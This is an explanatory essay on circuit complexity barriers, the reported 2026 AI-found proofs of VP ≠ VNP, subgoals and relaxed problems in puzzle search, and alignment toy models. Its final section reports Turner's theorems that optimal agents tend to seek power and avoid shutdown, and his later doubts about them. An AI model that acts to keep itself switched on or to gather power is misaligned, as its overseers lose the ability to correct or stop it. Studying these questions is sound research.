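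Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But his counting argument doesn't identify any of these hard functions, let alone one in NP. In 2022 the best proven lower bound for a specific function, with every kind of two-input gate allowed, was about 3.1n gates.

### Circuits with few layers

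In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, restricted the problem to circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as n grows, though each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. They proved that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd).

The proof is short for circuits with two layers. Suppose the circuit is an OR of ANDs, which read the inputs or their negations. If one AND does not read some input, then flipping that input while the AND outputs 1 changes the parity but leaves the circuit's output at 1, so the circuit is wrong in one of the two cases. Every AND must therefore read all n inputs, so it outputs 1 in only one case. Parity is odd in 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, or 524,288 for n = 20.

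For more layers, the proof fixes most of the inputs at random. An AND that reads many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0 and drop out, so the ANDs that survive read only a few. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that one can then usually rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs. The two adjacent layers of ANDs then merge into one. Repeating the step leaves two layers, with ANDs that read only a few inputs each. But parity with some inputs fixed is still parity, or its opposite, on the rest, and as we just saw, this requires ANDs that read every remaining input. For d layers the argument gives a lower bound of roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)).

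A program can compute parity in one pass through the input, so the theorem shows that these circuits are weak but reveals little about which problems are hard for ordinary computers. The methods also did not extend far. In 1987 Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky used polynomials over finite fields to handle circuits with additional gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by a given prime, such as 3. Their method does not work for divisibility by 6, because the remainders modulo 6 do not form a field.

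### Circuits without NOT gates

Razborov had already proved in 1985 that clique itself is hard for another restricted kind of circuit, the monotone circuit, which has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Monotone circuits can compute clique, because adding friendships never destroys a clique. Razborov showed that they need more than polynomially many gates to do so, and Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana soon improved the bound to exponential.

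The proof uses two kinds of test network. The first consists of a clique of k people and no other friendships. The second is made by giving each person one of k − 1 colours and linking every two people whose colours differ. Any k people then include two of the same colour, who are not friends, so there is no clique of size k. Razborov replaced each gate with an approximate version that gives the wrong answer on only a few of the test networks. The circuit made of approximate gates can compute only very simple functions, and these are wrong on a large share of the tests. Since each gate adds few errors, the original circuit must have many gates.

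This result concerns the right problem and leaves out only NOT gates, so extending it to P ≠ NP would require showing that NOT gates never reduce the number of gates needed by very much. Razborov found evidence against this in the same year. He proved that monotone circuits also need more than polynomially many gates to decide whether everyone in a network can pair off with a friend, even though Jack Edmonds had found a fast algorithm for that problem in 1965.

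In 1988 Éva Tardos showed that allowing NOT gates can exponentially reduce the number of gates a monotone function needs. Alon and Boppana's argument applies to any monotone function that outputs 1 on the cliques and 0 on the coloured networks, whatever it outputs on other networks. László Lovász had defined a number that always lies between the size of a network's largest clique and the number of colours needed to give friends different colours. This number is at least k for the cliques and at most k − 1 for the coloured networks, and a computer can approximate it in polynomial time. Tardos used it to define a monotone function that ordinary circuits compute easily but that needs exponentially many gates without NOT. Like a near miss in the Kakeya problem, her function satisfies every condition the proof uses but lacks the property one wants to prove, which is being hard for ordinary circuits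 to compute.

The transfer argument does work for a class of functions that Stuart Berkowitz considered. These are 0 whenever fewer than k input bits are 1, and 1 whenever more than k are. That leaves only inputs with exactly k ones, where a given bit is 0 if and only if at least k of the other bits are 1. Small monotone circuits can check that condition, so they can replace the NOT gates. Clique has versions of this type that are as hard as any NP problem, and a strong enough monotone bound for one of them would prove P ≠ NP. But Razborov's tests do not help here, because his cliques contain few friendships and his coloured networks contain many, while the difficult cases all contain the same number of friendships.

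### Why natural proofs cannot work

In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich found a common pattern in many of these proofs. Such a proof picks a property and shows that the function of interest has it but no function with a small circuit does. Razborov and Rudich called the proof natural if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and testing a function for it takes time polynomial in the length of the function's complete table of 2ⁿ values.

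The proof about parity is natural. For 20 inputs, one could use the property, which parity has, that fixing any 14 of them never makes the function constant. There are about 635 million ways to fix 14 inputs, and each leaves 64 values. A random function takes the same value in all 64 places with probability 1 in 2⁶³, so the chance that any of these ways makes it constant is below one in ten billion. Nearly all functions therefore have the property. Testing it takes about 40 billion look-ups, less than the square of the table's length.

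Razborov and Rudich then showed that a natural proof against all small circuits would break cryptography. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which a small circuit can compute given a secret key. Someone without the key should not be able to tell such a function from a random one in any feasible time.

Suppose a natural proof exists, and we have to guess whether a function is random or comes from a key. We write out the function's table and test for the property. The property is common, so a random function has it reasonably often, but a function that comes from a key never has it, because it has a small circuit. So over many trials, the test distinguishes the two kinds.

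The test is slow, but it is still fast enough to break the cryptography. For n = 100 the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so a test whose running time is the cube of the table's size takes 2³⁰⁰ steps. But the key can be much longer than the input. If the best attack on a key of k bits takes about 2 to the power √k steps, then breaking a million-bit key should take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ that the natural proof's test would need. So if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial.

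The barrier requires that some secure pseudorandom function exists, not that any system now in use is secure. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in some widely used algorithms. But breaking those algorithms would not remove the barrier as long as others remain secure.

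Two other barriers are well known. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that giving every program the same imaginary instant subroutine can make P equal NP or make them differ, depending on the subroutine. A proof that would still work whichever subroutine was added therefore cannot settle P versus NP. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended this barrier to the main algebraic techniques that had got round it.

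### Determinants and permanents

Leslie Valiant proposed an analogous problem in 1979, in which addition and multiplication replace the logical gates. Take a square table of numbers, such as

1 2
3 4

and pick one number from each row without using a column twice. One can pick 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. The determinant is the difference of the two products, 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent is their sum, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For an n × n table there are n! products. The determinant gives half of them a minus sign, and the permanent adds them all.

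The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. If we subtract three times the first row above from the second, the second row becomes 0 and −2, and the determinant is just 1 × (−2). Clearing entries this way gives the determinant of a large table in a polynomial number of steps. The method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same subtraction changes it from 10 to −2. For a 20 × 20 table, Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) estimates roughly 160,000 steps for the determinant and 420 million for the permanent. Each extra row roughly doubles the work for the permanent.

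The permanent also counts solutions. Suppose the rows of a matrix are people, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the person can do the job and 0 if not. The permanent is then the number of ways to give everyone a different job. Finding one way is easy, but Valiant proved that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial by adding and multiplying variables and constants, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP, named after Valiant, is the class of polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many gates, provided that the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial. A polynomial in VNP is the sum of a VP polynomial over all ways of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1, and this sum can have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP, while the permanent is as hard as any polynomial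 in VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. Outside those systems, VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no small algebraic circuits.

Pólya had worked on a relative of this problem. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, changing b to −b turns the determinant ad − bc into the permanent ad + bc. In 1913 Pólya asked whether changing signs could do this for larger tables, and Gábor Szegő showed that it can't. The 3 × 3 determinant has three products with plus signs and three with minus signs. Each entry occurs in exactly one product of each group, so changing its sign flips one sign in each group. The numbers of minus signs in the two groups start at 0 and 3 and always differ by an odd number, so they can never both be 0, as the permanent requires.

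One can still write the permanent as the determinant of a larger table. Bruno Grenet found a construction of size 2ⁿ − 1 for the n × n permanent, which is 7 when n = 3. Part of Valiant's problem is whether a table of polynomial size would be enough.

### The proofs of November 2026

Anthropic posted a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI posted another about four hours later. Both came with Lean code. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper. The Lean version of Anthropic's proof is about 73,000 lines long.

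Until then, the known bounds for the permanent were fixed powers of n. For formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse intermediate results, *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* gives n⁴/log n. Anthropic's new bound for circuits is 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), leaving out a constant factor in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2, this equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent reaches 10 only at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its exponent reaches 10 only at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits for the permanent have about 2ⁿ gates, so the minimum size could be far higher than either bound. The same bounds apply to the size of a determinant that equals the permanent.

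Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had planned to reach these results through their geometric complexity theory. It uses algebraic geometry and the study of symmetry to separate the permanent from the determinant, as a first step towards P versus NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof splits the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization, which means constructing an object that differs from every item on a list.

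Diagonalization is one of the oldest techniques in the subject. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thinks it lets both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. Diagonalization works with one specially constructed object, so the proof need not rely on a property that many functions share. He could not yet explain how the proofs avoid an algebraic counterpart of the 1975 barrier. That matters for the original problem because diagonalization on its own usually still works when every program has the same instant subroutine.

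### What implies what

Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if some NP problem needs Boolean circuits larger than every polynomial, then VP ≠ VNP, so solving the Boolean problem this way would also solve the algebraic one. Suppose instead that the permanent had small algebraic circuits. Logic gates could carry out their additions and multiplications modulo a prime, and so count the solutions of any NP problem. A count above zero means that a solution exists, so every NP problem would have small Boolean circuits, contradicting the assumption.

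The difficulty is that an algebraic circuit may contain constants such as √2 or π, which logical gates can't store exactly. Bürgisser replaces them with remainders modulo a suitable prime. Over the complex numbers, he finds the prime by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for a wider class of functions than Dirichlet L-functions.

Nobody knows an argument in the opposite direction. An algebraic circuit has to compute the right polynomial for every input, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answers for 0s and 1s and may use the bits in any way. For example, a Boolean circuit can tell whether a whole number is odd from its last bit, but no polynomial is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd one, because a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many zeros.

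Fortnow gives another reason to suspect that algebraic circuits are much weaker. A program can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by feeding it random numbers, since a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero at a random point. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the output 1, is as hard as any NP problem, even for circuits with two layers. The November theorem does not imply even the closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP, which Fortnow says is weaker than the claim that NP problems need large circuits, because it concerns counting solutions and circuits of limited depth.

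In Pólya's terms, this is a unilateral reduction, and the researchers have solved the less ambitious problem. Their result supports the larger claim that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence in that claim had fallen from 97% to 95% in the autumn, and the proofs raised it to 96%.

The autumn drop came from the failure of a stronger claim, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with n, which would imply P ≠ NP. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that this algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√(log n)) time. For a million variables, this reduces the exponent only from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, so the algorithm is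 nowhere near polynomial, but it disproves a hypothesis that many researchers had used as a sharper substitute for P ≠ NP.

### Aaronson and Fortnow

On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". His main reason was another proof, about matrix multiplication, that OpenAI had posted the night before. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent below 3 in the late 1960s, and OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4. The new proof shows that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On the same evening, OpenAI posted matching upper and lower bounds for the number of linear gates needed to compute a Fourier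 transform. To Aaronson, all this looked like the start of a new body of theory rather than a few isolated successes.

Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he wrote on 3 December, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and in his view we have no real way to understand what algorithms can do. A neural network with suitable weights might be one of those algorithms, and nobody can explain why neural networks work as well as they do. Fortnow sees no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to asking many cavemen to work together to get to the moon. In his view, VP ≠ VNP is a major step towards proving lower bounds, but it does not provide a technique that can handle unrestricted computation.

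Two other researchers hold views closer to Fortnow's on this point. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, relays their comments to New Scientist. Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the proofs go far beyond what mathematicians could do before, but that it is not yet clear how widely the tools apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

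Fortnow's argument about the mathematics is stronger than his forecast about AI. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still maintains that it won't come up with the techniques for P versus NP on its own. A reader of his December post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The reader cited the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which must also have looked hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement.

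Aaronson's evidence shows that experts, including himself, have been bad at judging which lower bounds are too hard to prove. But the lower bounds he cites are for circuits that do arithmetic, and none of them limits what a program can do with bits. They are a reason to expect more surprises, but they don't supply any part of the missing transfer argument. A proof that some NP problem needs even n² ordinary logic gates would be more direct evidence for his view, and he does not cite one.

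## Subgoals in sliding-tile puzzles and Rubik's Cube

Nobody can tell in advance which easier version of P versus NP will help, but puzzles with a fixed set of positions and moves are simple enough for researchers to prove when subgoals and relaxed rules save work and when they only add to it. Most of these results date from the 1980s and 1990s, when much AI research was about searching through positions.

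The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. Any tile next to the empty square can slide into it. A computer can search all 181,440 positions reachable from a given start. Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions. Korf (1985) estimated in *Macro-Operators* that finding a solution by search, at a million twists per second, would take 700,000 years on average.

### Three kinds of subgoals

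The obvious way to divide such a puzzle into subgoals is to put the pieces in place one at a time. Whether this works depends on how the subgoals affect each other. Richard Korf classified these relationships in 1987, and *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) restates his classification. Subgoals are independent if they can be achieved in any order, like setting the dials of a combination lock. They are serializable if they can be achieved in some order without undoing an earlier one, like putting on socks and then shoes. They are non-serializable if every order requires undoing an earlier subgoal.

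The pieces of Rubik's Cube are non-serializable as subgoals. This is easiest to see on the 2×2×2 version, which has eight corner pieces. Each twist turns a layer of four pieces. Suppose the top four are finished. The other four can be in 24 orders. Three of them can each have any of three orientations, which together determine the orientation of the fourth, so there are 24 × 27 = 648 arrangements. The top layer stays together only if the solver turns the bottom layer against it, and doing so solves just four of the 648 arrangements, including the one that is already solved. In the other 644, the solver has to break up the finished layer. Starting with different pieces doesn't avoid the problem, and Korf notes that every published solution temporarily disturbs pieces that are already in place.

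Subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution" never undo each other, but the only known way to tell whether a twist has achieved one is to search for the solution.

Korf also tested whether the number of finished pieces is at least a rough measure of progress. A computer calculated the true distance to the solution for all 3,674,160 positions of the 2×2×2 Cube. The average is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. He compared these distances with four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces in place or the number of neighbouring pairs that fit together. None of the scores was a useful measure of progress. The positions that looked closest to solved were, on average, farther from the solution than a typical position.

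### Moves that repair what they disturb

Korf's remedy is the macro-operator, or macro, a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb finished pieces on the way but restores them all by the end and puts one more in place. Take this position of the 8-puzzle, in which tile 1 and the empty square are where they belong and tile 2 is in the bottom left corner:

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 6 3 | 1 2 3 |
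| 8 □ 4 | 8 □ 4 |
| 2 7 5 | 7 6 5 |

Korf's macro for this case slides the tiles 6, 1, 8, 2, 7, 6, 2, 8, 1 and 2, in that order. Each tile moves into the empty square, so readers can follow the list on a real puzzle. The second move pushes tile 1 out of its corner, and the ninth brings it back just before tile 2 moves into place. The macro guarantees the positions of only tiles 1 and 2 and the empty square, although in this example the other tiles also end up in the right places.

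Korf's program stores its macros in a table, with a column for each piece and a row for each position the piece might occupy. To solve a puzzle, it finds the next piece, applies the macro listed for that piece's position, and moves on to the next column. It does no searching at this stage and composes the solution by carrying out the macros one after another.

The table is small because the program deals with one piece at a time. The empty square can be in nine places. Once it is in the centre, tile 1 can be in eight places, then tile 2 in seven, and so on down to three for tile 6. The last two tiles must then be right as well, or the puzzle has no solution. Multiplying these numbers gives the 181,440 positions, but the table has only one macro for each wrong place a piece can be in, so the numbers are added after subtracting one from each: 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35.

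| Puzzle | Positions | Macros | Moves in longest macro | Moves in average solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 14 | 39.78 |
| 15-puzzle (4 by 4) | about 10¹³ | 119 | 24 | 139.40 |
| 2×2×2 Cube | 3,674,160 | 75 | 11 | 27.00 |
| 3×3×3 Cube | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 14 | 86.38 |

Filling the table for the full Cube took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the time. In an informal survey, ten people who could solve the Cube needed 125 moves on average, compared with about 86 for the program.

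Korf proved that such a table exists if one can order the pieces so that the effect of a move on each piece depends only on that piece and the earlier ones. In the 8-puzzle, whether a tile can move depends on where the empty square is, so the empty square has to come first. On the Cube, a piece's position after a twist depends only on its position before the twist, so any order works. The property also depends on how one describes the puzzle, and the 8-puzzle loses it if one records which tile is in each square instead of which square each tile is in. Tom Bylander showed in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* that deciding whether a problem has this property is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

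Macros make solutions longer, because finished pieces have to move out of the way and back. On the 2×2×2 Cube, the average solution takes 27 moves instead of 8.76. Korf compares subgoals to stepping stones across a river, where the difficulty depends on the widest gap between stones rather than the width of the river. By this measure, subgoals do not help on the 2×2×2 Cube, because the longest macro has 11 moves, as many as the shortest solution of the most scrambled position. The table's advantage is that a program makes it once and can then use it for every position.

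Macros can even make an ordinary search worse if a program adds them as extra moves. *A Selective Macro-Learning Algorithm and Its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* points out that they increase the number of choices at every step, so a program has to be selective about which ones it keeps.

### Letting the tiles pile up

Relaxation helps with a different task, finding the shortest solution. A tile in the 8-puzzle can move only to a neighbouring square that is empty. If we drop the requirement that the square be empty, tiles can share a square, and each can go straight to its place. The number of moves needed is then the sum of the tiles' distances from their places, counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

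In the position above, tile 2 is three steps from its place, tile 6 is two and tile 7 is one, so the relaxed puzzle takes six moves. Every solution of the original puzzle is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the original takes at least six. It takes ten. Korf's search found the shortest macro for each entry in the table, and any solution of this position would have qualified for the ten-move macro's entry, so no solution is shorter. The four extra moves come from tiles 1 and 8, which start in the right places but have to step aside for other tiles and return, as they don't in the relaxed puzzle.

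A lower bound on the number of moves remaining can still guide a search. In the method called A* (pronounced "A star"), a program adds the number of moves made so far to the estimated number remaining for each position it reaches, and always continues from the position with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the first solved position the program selects gives a shortest solution. Blind search has no estimates, so it works outwards from the start in every direction.

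### Valtorta's theorem

People came up with the sum of distances, and researchers hoped that programs could produce such estimates themselves by dropping a rule and solving the easier problem that results. Marco Valtorta called these easier problems auxiliary problems, as Pólya did. In *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (1983; journal version 1984), Valtorta proved that one natural way of producing estimates from them is never worthwhile.

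Suppose the relaxed problem keeps all the positions and moves of the original, though it may add more, and the program finds its estimates by blind search in the relaxed problem. Suppose also that work is measured by the number of positions expanded, meaning positions from which the program has listed the possible moves. Then A* and the searches for its estimates together expand at least every position that blind search would have had to expand in the original.

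To see why, suppose the shortest solution has ten moves, and take a position S seven moves from the start. Blind search has to expand S, because it is closer than the goal. There are three possibilities for A*:

- It expands S.
- It reaches S but leaves it unexpanded. To do so it needs an estimate for S, and the search for that estimate begins by expanding S in the relaxed problem.
- It never reaches S, because it stops at some position M on the way, say four moves from the start. It stops there because the estimate for M is at least six, which brings the total to ten. The search behind this estimate must have expanded everything less than six moves from M in the relaxed problem. S is three moves from M in the original and can't be farther away in the relaxed problem, where there are only more moves to choose from. So that search expanded S.

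Nils Nilsson noted in *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that perfect estimates would save nothing if each required a complete search. Valtorta's theorem later extended this to imperfect estimates from easier problems.

The theorem doesn't apply to the sum of distances because computing it needs no search. When tiles can share a square, the relaxed puzzle splits into eight separate problems, each of which can be solved by counting squares. *A New Result on the Complexity*, a 1992 paper by Othar Hansson, Andrew Mayer and Valtorta, extends the theorem to chains of relaxed problems, but makes an exception for problems that a program can split up or simplify like this. Valtorta thought that getting a program to recognise such a shortcut would be extremely difficult. He also admitted that his measure of computational work has a serious weakness, since it counts expanding a position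 in the easier problem as no less work than in the original.

### Merging positions

Robert Holte and colleagues got round the theorem by merging positions instead of adding moves. Their paper *Hierarchical A\** illustrates this with a square grid in which the task is to go from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. On a 100-by-100 grid, blind search expands nearly 5,000 squares. Ignoring height merges each column into a single position and reduces the grid to a line of 100. One search along the line gives the exact distance to the goal from every column. A\* then goes straight along the bottom row, so the two searches together expand about 200 positions.

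The proof of Valtorta's theorem still applies, but it now shows only that the program expands either S or the merged position containing S. One merged position can stand for a hundred original positions, so the program may expand fewer positions in total.

In practice, when Holte and colleagues first tried the method on eight problems, it expanded more positions than blind search on all of them. On the Towers of Hanoi with seven disks, it expanded over 17 times as many, because the program searched the same merged positions again for each new estimate. After they made it store its earlier results and merged positions into larger groups, it expanded between 1% and 32% fewer positions than blind search on all eight problems. The running times were about the same as before, because the extra bookkeeping offset the gain.

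Merging is more useful when the same stored distances can be used for many problems. Ignoring the edge pieces of the full Cube leaves 88,179,840 arrangements of the corners, few enough for a computer to store the distance for each. In 1997 Korf used tables of this kind to find shortest solutions for the full Cube.

### Plans that cannot be filled in

An easier problem can also provide an outline of the solution instead of an estimate. A planning program may first ignore some details, find an abstract plan, and then fill in the missing steps. Suppose there are three choices at each step and the full plan has 20 steps. Searching for it directly means considering up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. If an abstract plan divides the work into four gaps of five steps each, filling them in means considering up to 4 × 3⁵ = 972 sequences, in addition to the search for the abstract plan. Doubling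 the length of the plan would double this number to 1,944, but it would square the number for direct search. Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under suitable assumptions, abstraction can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

One of these assumptions is that the program can always fill in the abstract plan. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied it in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A problem and its abstract version have this property if every abstract plan can be completed into a full solution whenever a full solution exists. For example, a robot may have to reach the next room through one of two locked doors, while the abstract problem ignores the locks. If the keys to both doors are within reach, the robot can fill in a plan that uses either door. If the left door's key is in the next room,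 a robot that planned to use the left door has to start again with the right one.

In their 1994 journal article *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculate how much work planning takes when the property fails. Their model has several levels of detail, and a plan at one level can be filled in at the next with probability p. The property holds when p = 1. Filling in a plan takes more work at each successive level, because the plan gets longer and has more gaps.

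*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992) reports that abstraction saves a lot of work when p, the probability that an abstract plan can be filled in, is very high or very low, but may save nothing in between. When p is high, most plans succeed. When p is low, a bad plan tends to fail at once, before the program has done much work on it. At intermediate values, a bad plan can get through several levels and fail only after the program has done a lot of work. In experiments with two planning programs, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans could be filled in, and sometimes slowed it when they could not.

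Even a plan that can be filled in may reduce the search very little if its gaps interact. If the program has to solve two of the five-step gaps together, the search for that pair grows from 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If it has to solve all four together, the search grows back to 3.5 billion sequences. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives conditions under which a program can fill in each abstract step separately and the complete plan is guaranteed to reach the goal.

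### Easy one at a time

Lipovetzky and Geffner proved in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that, in many families of standard test problems for planning programs, a program can achieve any single goal in low polynomial time. But the actual test problems require a program to achieve several goals at once.

Solving for one goal at a time can work well when reaching one goal doesn't undo another. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that solves small training problems this way and turns the solutions into general rules, such as how to fetch an object and put it where it belongs. The planner did much better than earlier ones on problems of this kind, such as parcel delivery. The goals still interact if one wants the shortest plan, because the best route depends on all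 the parcels together. Finding any plan for these problems takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

A problem can be hard because of how its parts interact, even when each part is easy. Pólya's "decomposing and recombining" includes both steps, and recombining can be the harder one. Before counting solved parts as progress, it helps to check whether they stay solved during work on the next part. Someone who has finished the top layer of the 2×2×2 Cube has half the pieces in place, but will almost certainly have to take that layer apart again to solve the rest.

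## Small models in alignment research: power-seeking and superposition

When alignment researchers relax a problem, they rarely get a guarantee like the lower bound from the relaxed 8-puzzle. Two of their best-known toy models concern why an AI system might seek power and why single neurons in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers solved both toy problems but had trouble applying the results to real systems.

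A solved toy problem can give researchers a concept that helps them think more clearly about the original problem, a tool that works on real systems, or an assurance, meaning a justified conclusion about what a real system will or won't do.

### Turner's advice

In *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020), Alex Turner, then writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, described newcomers who give up on alignment because they try to meet every requirement at once. He advised them to drop or weaken requirements until the problem is "still a little confusing" but they can make some progress.

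Turner warned that relaxation doesn't help with a badly posed problem such as free will, where it is unclear what would count as a solution. Turner also warned that the relaxed problem must keep part of the difficulty, which is also the point of Conway's version of Pólya's slogan. A reader added that researchers have to keep switching between the questions "Could we solve this if we assumed Y?" and "Can we assume Y?" Answering the second requires a transfer argument.

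One of Turner's examples was his own work in 2018 on stopping an AI agent from causing harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase. An agent that loses points for every broken vase has a reason to stop people from breaking theirs, while one that loses points only for vases it breaks itself has a reason to make somebody else break them. Turner tried assuming unlimited computing power, and then a perfect model of the world, but neither helped. Then he assumed an exact formula for what people value, which let him define harm as a loss in the agent's ability to serve those values. Nobody has such a formula, so he replaced it with a penalty for any change in the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. This gave him a usable method without the unrealistic assumption, though by 2020 he knew of loopholes in it.

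### Four states and a vote

Turner's other example was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. He could not explain why this should be so in general, so he turned to small Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a reward for each state. In his relaxed problem, the agent knows all of these and always takes the actions that earn the most reward.

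An agent moves among four states: Start, Off, A and B. From Start, it can go to A or to Off, where it stays forever. From A, it can stay or move to B, and from B, it can stay or return to A. Only the long-run average reward counts, so the reward at Start doesn't matter. The other three states have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Off | A | B | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
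| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutting down is best in two of the six cases and staying on is best in four. Any three different numbers would give the same result. If there were 99 states to stay in besides Off, shutting down would be best in only one of every 100 cases.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Whenever Off has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best place instead. Each case where shutdown is best therefore has a matching case where staying on is best, so shutdown can never be best in more than half of the cases. The argument works whenever the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another. It also applies to Pac-Man without the usual scoring, because dying leads only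 to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of others.

The same paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the best reward an agent could obtain from that state on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. A has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The definition makes precise the everyday idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

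The definition also showed that the best policy does not always seek power, although one might think it does so almost by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one move gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest.

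### From reward functions to trained systems

Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner soon removed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, covers many ways of making decisions, as long as changing the rewards can redirect the choices. The four-state example shows why optimality matters so little. If an agent picks the best final state only four times in five and otherwise picks one of the three at random, it still shuts down just a third of the time, averaged over the six cases. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the remaining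 condition, which is that the theory applies to trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

He later doubted that they do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" and called his two papers irrelevant counting arguments. In reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the network. That doesn't mean the trained network pursues reward, just as learning from marked homework doesn't mean a student will keep seeking marks.

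Even if networks did pursue their rewards, counting would be a poor way to predict which networks training produces. Turner quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers from examples. Among the functions that fit the examples, far more give wrong answers everywhere else than add correctly. If counting were a reliable guide, trained networks would almost never learn to add, but in practice they do.

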